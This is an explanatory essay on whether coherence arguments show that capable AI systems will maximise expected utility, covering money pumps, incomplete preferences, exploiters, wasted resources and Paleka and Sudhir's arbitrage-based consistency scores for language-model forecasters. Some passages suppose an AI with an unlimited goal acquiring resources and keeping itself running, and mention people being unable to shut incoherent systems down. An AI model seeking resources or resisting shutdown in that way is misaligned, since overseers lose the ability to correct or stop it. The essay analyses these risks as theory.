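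Such a system would not be easy to cheat either. Bales imagines one that treats the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad. A swindler might offer to prevent such suffering for £100, but the system would have to consider whether he was lying and whether it could do more good by spending the money elsewhere.

This gap in the argument is fairly easy to repair. One can either drop continuity and use a more general theory, which rules out less behaviour, or keep continuity as a simplifying assumption, an option Bales thinks is worth taking seriously. Completeness is harder to do without, because Gustafsson's arguments for the other axioms assume it.

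### Incomplete preferences

In *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley, posting as EJT, argues that no theorem establishes the first premise. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is about which preferences expected utility can represent, not about losses. Dutch-book theorems are about losses, but they constrain degrees of belief, not preferences. Yudkowsky says that, as far as he understands it, the real argument is Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, and he admits that his own demonstrations are not proofs. Wald's theorem connects avoidable losses with expected utility, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

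Thornley's example of incomplete preferences is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. A person may prefer neither. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it, but she may still have no preference between the album and the egg with the dollar. No utility function can represent these preferences, because it would have to give the egg and the album the same number, and the egg with the dollar would then have a higher number than the album.

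Such a person could lose money. She owns the egg and is willing to swap it for the album, since she prefers neither. After that swap, she trades the album and a dollar for the egg, again having no preference, and ends up a dollar poorer. Unlike the academic with cyclic preferences, though, she could have refused both trades without acting against her preferences.

Thornley proposes a rule that protects her: after turning down an option, she never chooses anything she likes less than it. Once she has given up the egg, she won't take it back if it comes with a bill, so she keeps the album. He argues that following this rule makes an agent safe from every money pump against incomplete preferences. If the agent's strict preferences are transitive, and it knows which trades are coming and can predict its own choices, the rule also never requires it to act against a preference.

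The rule makes a choice depend on options that are no longer available, which Gustafsson considers irrational. That matters for what rationality requires, but predicting what an AI will do only requires considering whether it might follow such a rule. Its developers could build the rule in. But the rule requires memory. A system that forgets each conversation when it ends could swap the egg for the album in one conversation and accept the egg with the bill in the next.

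Readers of the post disputed how much it had shown. One of them offered a short theorem about an agent with a price for every move from one situation to another. Suppose the agent would pay $20 to move from x to y and $20 to move from y to z. If no round trip costs it money overall, it must demand at least $40 to move from z back to x, so its preferences cannot form a cycle. Thornley accepted the theorem but replied that it rules out only cycles, and expected utility requires more than that. The theorem also assumes completeness, because it gives the agent a definite price for every move. The owner of the egg has no such price, since a range of payments would leave her with no preference about the swap.

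This dispute was partly about whether earlier writers had made a mistake or had only left an assumption unstated. Both sides agreed that coherence arguments alone cannot show that an AI system will have the kind of goals that would make it dangerous. Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness succeeds if the aim is only to model how a system behaves, but he doesn't defend this view in detail. To methodical doubters of premise 1, Thornley's case seems stronger than Bales's, because a system with incomplete preferences can avoid sure losses while giving up little, and still have no utility function.

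### Who would exploit a very capable agent

Another reader of Thornley's post asked who would run a money pump on a superintelligence, since most money pumps look contrived and need an adversary. Bales raises the same difficulty for the second premise. An exploiter has to know the system's preferences and also be able to supply the goods. If the cyclic preferences concern a rare mineral, only somebody with access to it can profit from them.

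Bales cites neither Laibson and Yariv nor Schwartz, although their work supports his point. He asks whether exploiters exist. By Laibson and Yariv's theorem, even if they do, competition between them may eliminate what they could have taken. A system that buys electricity and computing time at posted prices is in much the same position as the households whose grocery purchases were inconsistent, in that it pays the same prices as everybody else.

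AI systems may be easier to exploit than people in one respect. Bales mentions in a footnote that an adversary might obtain a system's source code. Anyone with a working copy could test offers privately until they found a series of trades that the system would lose on, then use it against every other copy. They would no longer have to discover what each victim will accept or look for enough victims to justify the effort. Developers would then have a good reason to correct that fault, but not every fault that somebody might find.

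Satisfying the axioms would also give a system only limited protection. Fraudsters can still deceive an agent with perfectly coherent preferences, better-informed investors can profit at its expense, and governments can threaten it. An adversary who failed to find a money pump could use one of these methods instead.

Bales adds that some successful institutions have incoherent preferences. Suppose three directors of a company rank three plans:

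| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | X | Y | Z |
| Bob | Y | Z | X |
| Carol | Z | X | Y |

A board of three directors can prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, each by two votes to one. Many companies' boards still decide by majority vote despite strong competition, presumably because such cycles seldom do much harm or because voting has other advantages. This is weak evidence that incoherent agents can survive competition, and Bales calls evidence of this kind "handwavey". It may also not carry over to AI systems. Removing the cycle from a board might mean giving one director all the power, whereas a developer might be able to remove one from an AI system without giving up much.

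He also doubts that intelligence makes agents more coherent. Some researchers have found that many animals come closer than humans to satisfying the axioms. An agent that notices more differences between outcomes has more preferences to keep consistent, so it has more opportunities to contradict itself. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein applied a similar idea to AI in a 2023 essay subtitled "More Intelligent Agents Behave Less Coherently".

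Making a system coherent takes effort that developers could have spent on making it better at judging investments, which might save it more money than coherence would. Calculating expected utility exactly is also intractable if the system distinguishes between very many possible states of the world.

A third drawback arises if an AI system designs its own successor. Suppose the system prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. To make the successor's preferences transitive, it has to remove or reverse one of these preferences. If it reverses the third, the successor will pay to exchange C for A, even though the original system prefers C. The original system might therefore give its successor the same cycle, unless it expects the cycle to lead to worse outcomes than the change would.

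Bales concludes that the costs of complete immunity probably exceed the benefits. He accepts the weaker claim that developers and competition will push AI systems towards expected utility, especially in common situations and those where somebody is likely to exploit them. Someone replying to the reader who asked about exploiters made a similarly modest claim, that AI systems need not be perfectly coherent for the argument to matter, as long as people cannot rely on their incoherence to shut them down.

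### Waste without an exploiter

Yudkowsky's best examples do not need an exploiter. Suppose an agent would rather be in San Francisco than Berkeley, in San Jose than San Francisco, and in Berkeley than San Jose, and will pay $50 for each taxi ride. It returns to Berkeley $150 poorer. The driver isn't exploiting it, because he would have charged anybody the same fare.

Competition doesn't solve this problem, just as it didn't protect Laibson and Yariv's naive consumer from trading fees. Competition can remove a taxi company's excess profit, but the fare still has to cover fuel and the driver's time. Even if the rides were free, the agent would lose the hours it spent travelling without anyone else gaining them.

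An agent can also waste resources without trading in a circle. Arbital describes a hospital administrator with a fixed budget who cares only about saving as many lives as possible. He could spend $1 million on a liver transplant that saves one child, or $10,000 on hygiene training that saves an expected 100 people. If he pays for the transplant and turns down the training, he could have saved more people with less money. As long as each option is small compared with his budget, he saves the most lives only if his choices fit a single price per life, so that he accepts every option that costs less per life saved and rejects every option that costs more. He can do this without ever thinking about the price.

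This is the strongest defence of the second premise. Developers want a system that achieves more with the same resources, so they have a reason to remove such waste even if nobody is trying to exploit the system. Training can remove the waste without anyone diagnosing its cause, since a system that wastes $150 on taxis will score worse on any measure that counts money. A sufficiently capable system may also notice its own losses and change its behaviour. Grace (2021) defends the argument against critics such as Rohin Shah in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. Her title describes the conclusion as a force, which is easier to defend than a guarantee.

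The strength of the force depends on how often the waste occurs, how much it costs and how easy it is to remove. If a system makes a million purchases a day and wastes a cent on one in every thousand, it loses $10 a day, or $3,650 a year. A developer would correct this if it took an afternoon, but probably not if it required retraining the system. An inconsistency in how the system would choose between two disasters that never happen causes no losses, so training creates no pressure to remove it.

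Removing the waste also doesn't always make the preferences coherent. The taxi passenger could stop losing money by ranking the three cities, but it could also adopt a rule to refuse every ride when the rides on offer could take it in a circle. The rule would save the $150 but leave its preferences cyclic. It would still pay for a trip from any of the three cities to the one it preferred if that were the only trip on offer.

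Yudkowsky's conclusion is more cautious than the numbered argument. He accepts that perfect coherence requires too much computation. For example, a system might give a mathematical conjecture a probability of 0.3, then give 0.5 to the conjecture and a lemma both being true, because the lemma suggests a proof. These answers are inconsistent, since the probability that two statements are both true can't exceed the probability of either one, but the system only did more computation between them.

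He therefore predicts only that people will be unable to identify in advance any large incoherence in a highly optimised system. If an incoherence is simple enough for people to predict, the system can afford to detect it, and if it does enough damage, the system or its developers will remove it. Arbital lists several exceptions:

- Some incoherence may do no damage, so it would not be worth removing.
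- The process that makes a system capable may overlook a particular kind of incoherence, and the system may tolerate it too.
- Developers might produce a capable system by applying enormous computing power to fixed algorithms, and prevent it from modifying itself.
- There may be some better way of making decisions that is incoherent by present standards.

Yudkowsky also advises against a safety plan that would fail catastrophically if advanced systems turned out not to be coherent. Given these exceptions, it seems reasonable to expect capable systems to avoid large, frequent and visible waste, but not to assume that one utility function describes all their choices, including those in new situations.

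### What expected utility would predict

Even if we knew that a system maximised expected utility, we might be able to predict little about what it would do. Bales describes an agent that pays a penny to exchange an apple for a banana, another to exchange the banana for a carrot, and a third to exchange the carrot for an apple. Its preferences look cyclic, but it may want a banana at the first exchange, a carrot at the second and an apple at the third. A utility function that includes the time can represent these preferences, and under that function each exchange was worth the penny.

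The same method works for any behaviour, because one can always write down a utility function that gives a positive value to whatever the agent did and zero to everything else. The fourth premise is therefore false unless something limits which utility functions an AI system might have.

This also affects the first premise. Calling the taxi journey a waste assumes that the agent cares about money and its own location, and does not simply enjoy being driven around. Yudkowsky makes the assumption about money explicit. It is a sensible assumption about a system built to run a business, but it comes from knowing what the system is for, not from the axioms.

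Bales suggests that researchers might use current training methods to learn which utility functions are likely, or argue that simple ones are more probable. Suppose a system gains one unit of utility for every game of chess it wins, with no limit on when, where or how often it plays. It would have reason to acquire resources and keep itself running, because both would help it win more games. This prediction is informative, but it comes mostly from the assumption that the goal has no limits. Bales therefore recommends using expected utility alongside other models, such as game theory and less formal accounts of goals.

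### Arbitrage scores for language models

Researchers can measure the coherence of an AI system's beliefs by asking it related questions. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka and Sudhir, 2024) introduces an automated system that generates forecasting questions, derives logically related ones, and checks whether a language model's answers are consistent. It measures inconsistency by how much an arbitrageur could earn from it. For example, if a model gives the Democrats and the Republicans each a 60 per cent chance of winning the same presidential election, an arbitrageur can profit as a bookmaker would from the two rain tickets.

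To turn this profit into a score, one has to limit the stakes, because an arbitrageur who could trade without limit at fixed prices would earn as much as he liked from any error. One way is to let the price move as he trades. Under a logarithmic rule, a trader who moves the probability of an event from p to r receives ln(r/p) if the event happens and ln((1 − r)/(1 − p)) if it does not. In the election example, he moves both probabilities from 0.6 to 0.5. If either party wins, he receives

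ln(0.5/0.6) + ln(0.5/0.4) ≈ −0.182 + 0.223 = 0.041.

This is the most he can be sure of earning, so the model's score is 0.041. A coherent pair of forecasts would score zero.

The score does not depend only on how far the probabilities are from adding up to 1:

| Probability of an event | Probability that it does not happen | Sum | Guaranteed profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.51 | 1.02 | 0.0004 |
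| 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 0.041 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.80 | 1.02 |
| 0.03 | 0.99 | 1.02 | 0.005 |

The first and last rows have the same sum, but the last row's score is about fourteen times as high. One of its answers implies that the event has a 3 per cent chance and the other implies 1 per cent, which is a large disagreement for an event this rare.

The same approach works for conditional probabilities. Suppose a model gives a 60 per cent chance that a central bank will cut interest rates, a 70 per cent chance of a recession if it does, and a 20 per cent chance of both. The first two answers imply that the third should be 42 per cent. Arbital shows that, with these probabilities as prices, a trader can profit by selling ten tickets on each of the first two and buying ten on the third. The tickets on the second are refunded if the bank does not cut rates. The trader makes 4 if the bank leaves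 rates uncut and 1 if it cuts them, whether or not a recession follows.

Since consistent forecasts can still be inaccurate, Paleka and Sudhir compared their consistency measures with Brier scores, which measure accuracy by the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Models that contradicted themselves less also tended to forecast better. This is useful because researchers can measure consistency immediately but must wait for events to measure accuracy.

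Some of this correlation is to be expected from how the Brier score is calculated. If a model gives each of two parties a 60 per cent chance and one of them wins, its squared errors are 0.16 and 0.36, which total 0.52. At 50 per cent each, the total would be 0.50 whichever party won. Training a model to reduce its Brier score therefore pushes it somewhat towards coherence, even without an arbitrageur. But better information reduces the score much more. If a model gives one party 80 per cent and the other 20 per cent, and the favourite wins 80 per cent of the time, the total averages 0.32.

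The result is evidence that better forecasters have more coherent beliefs, at least among the language models that Paleka and Sudhir tested in 2024. It does not show that the more capable models of 2026 are more coherent in general. Forecasting is only one ability, and a model with perfectly consistent probabilities could still have cyclic preferences.

A comparable test of preferences could offer a system every pair from a list of outcomes and count the cycles among its choices. If it chose at random, about a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a cycle, so a much lower figure would show some consistency. But a system that always chose the outcome that came first alphabetically would also produce no cycles.
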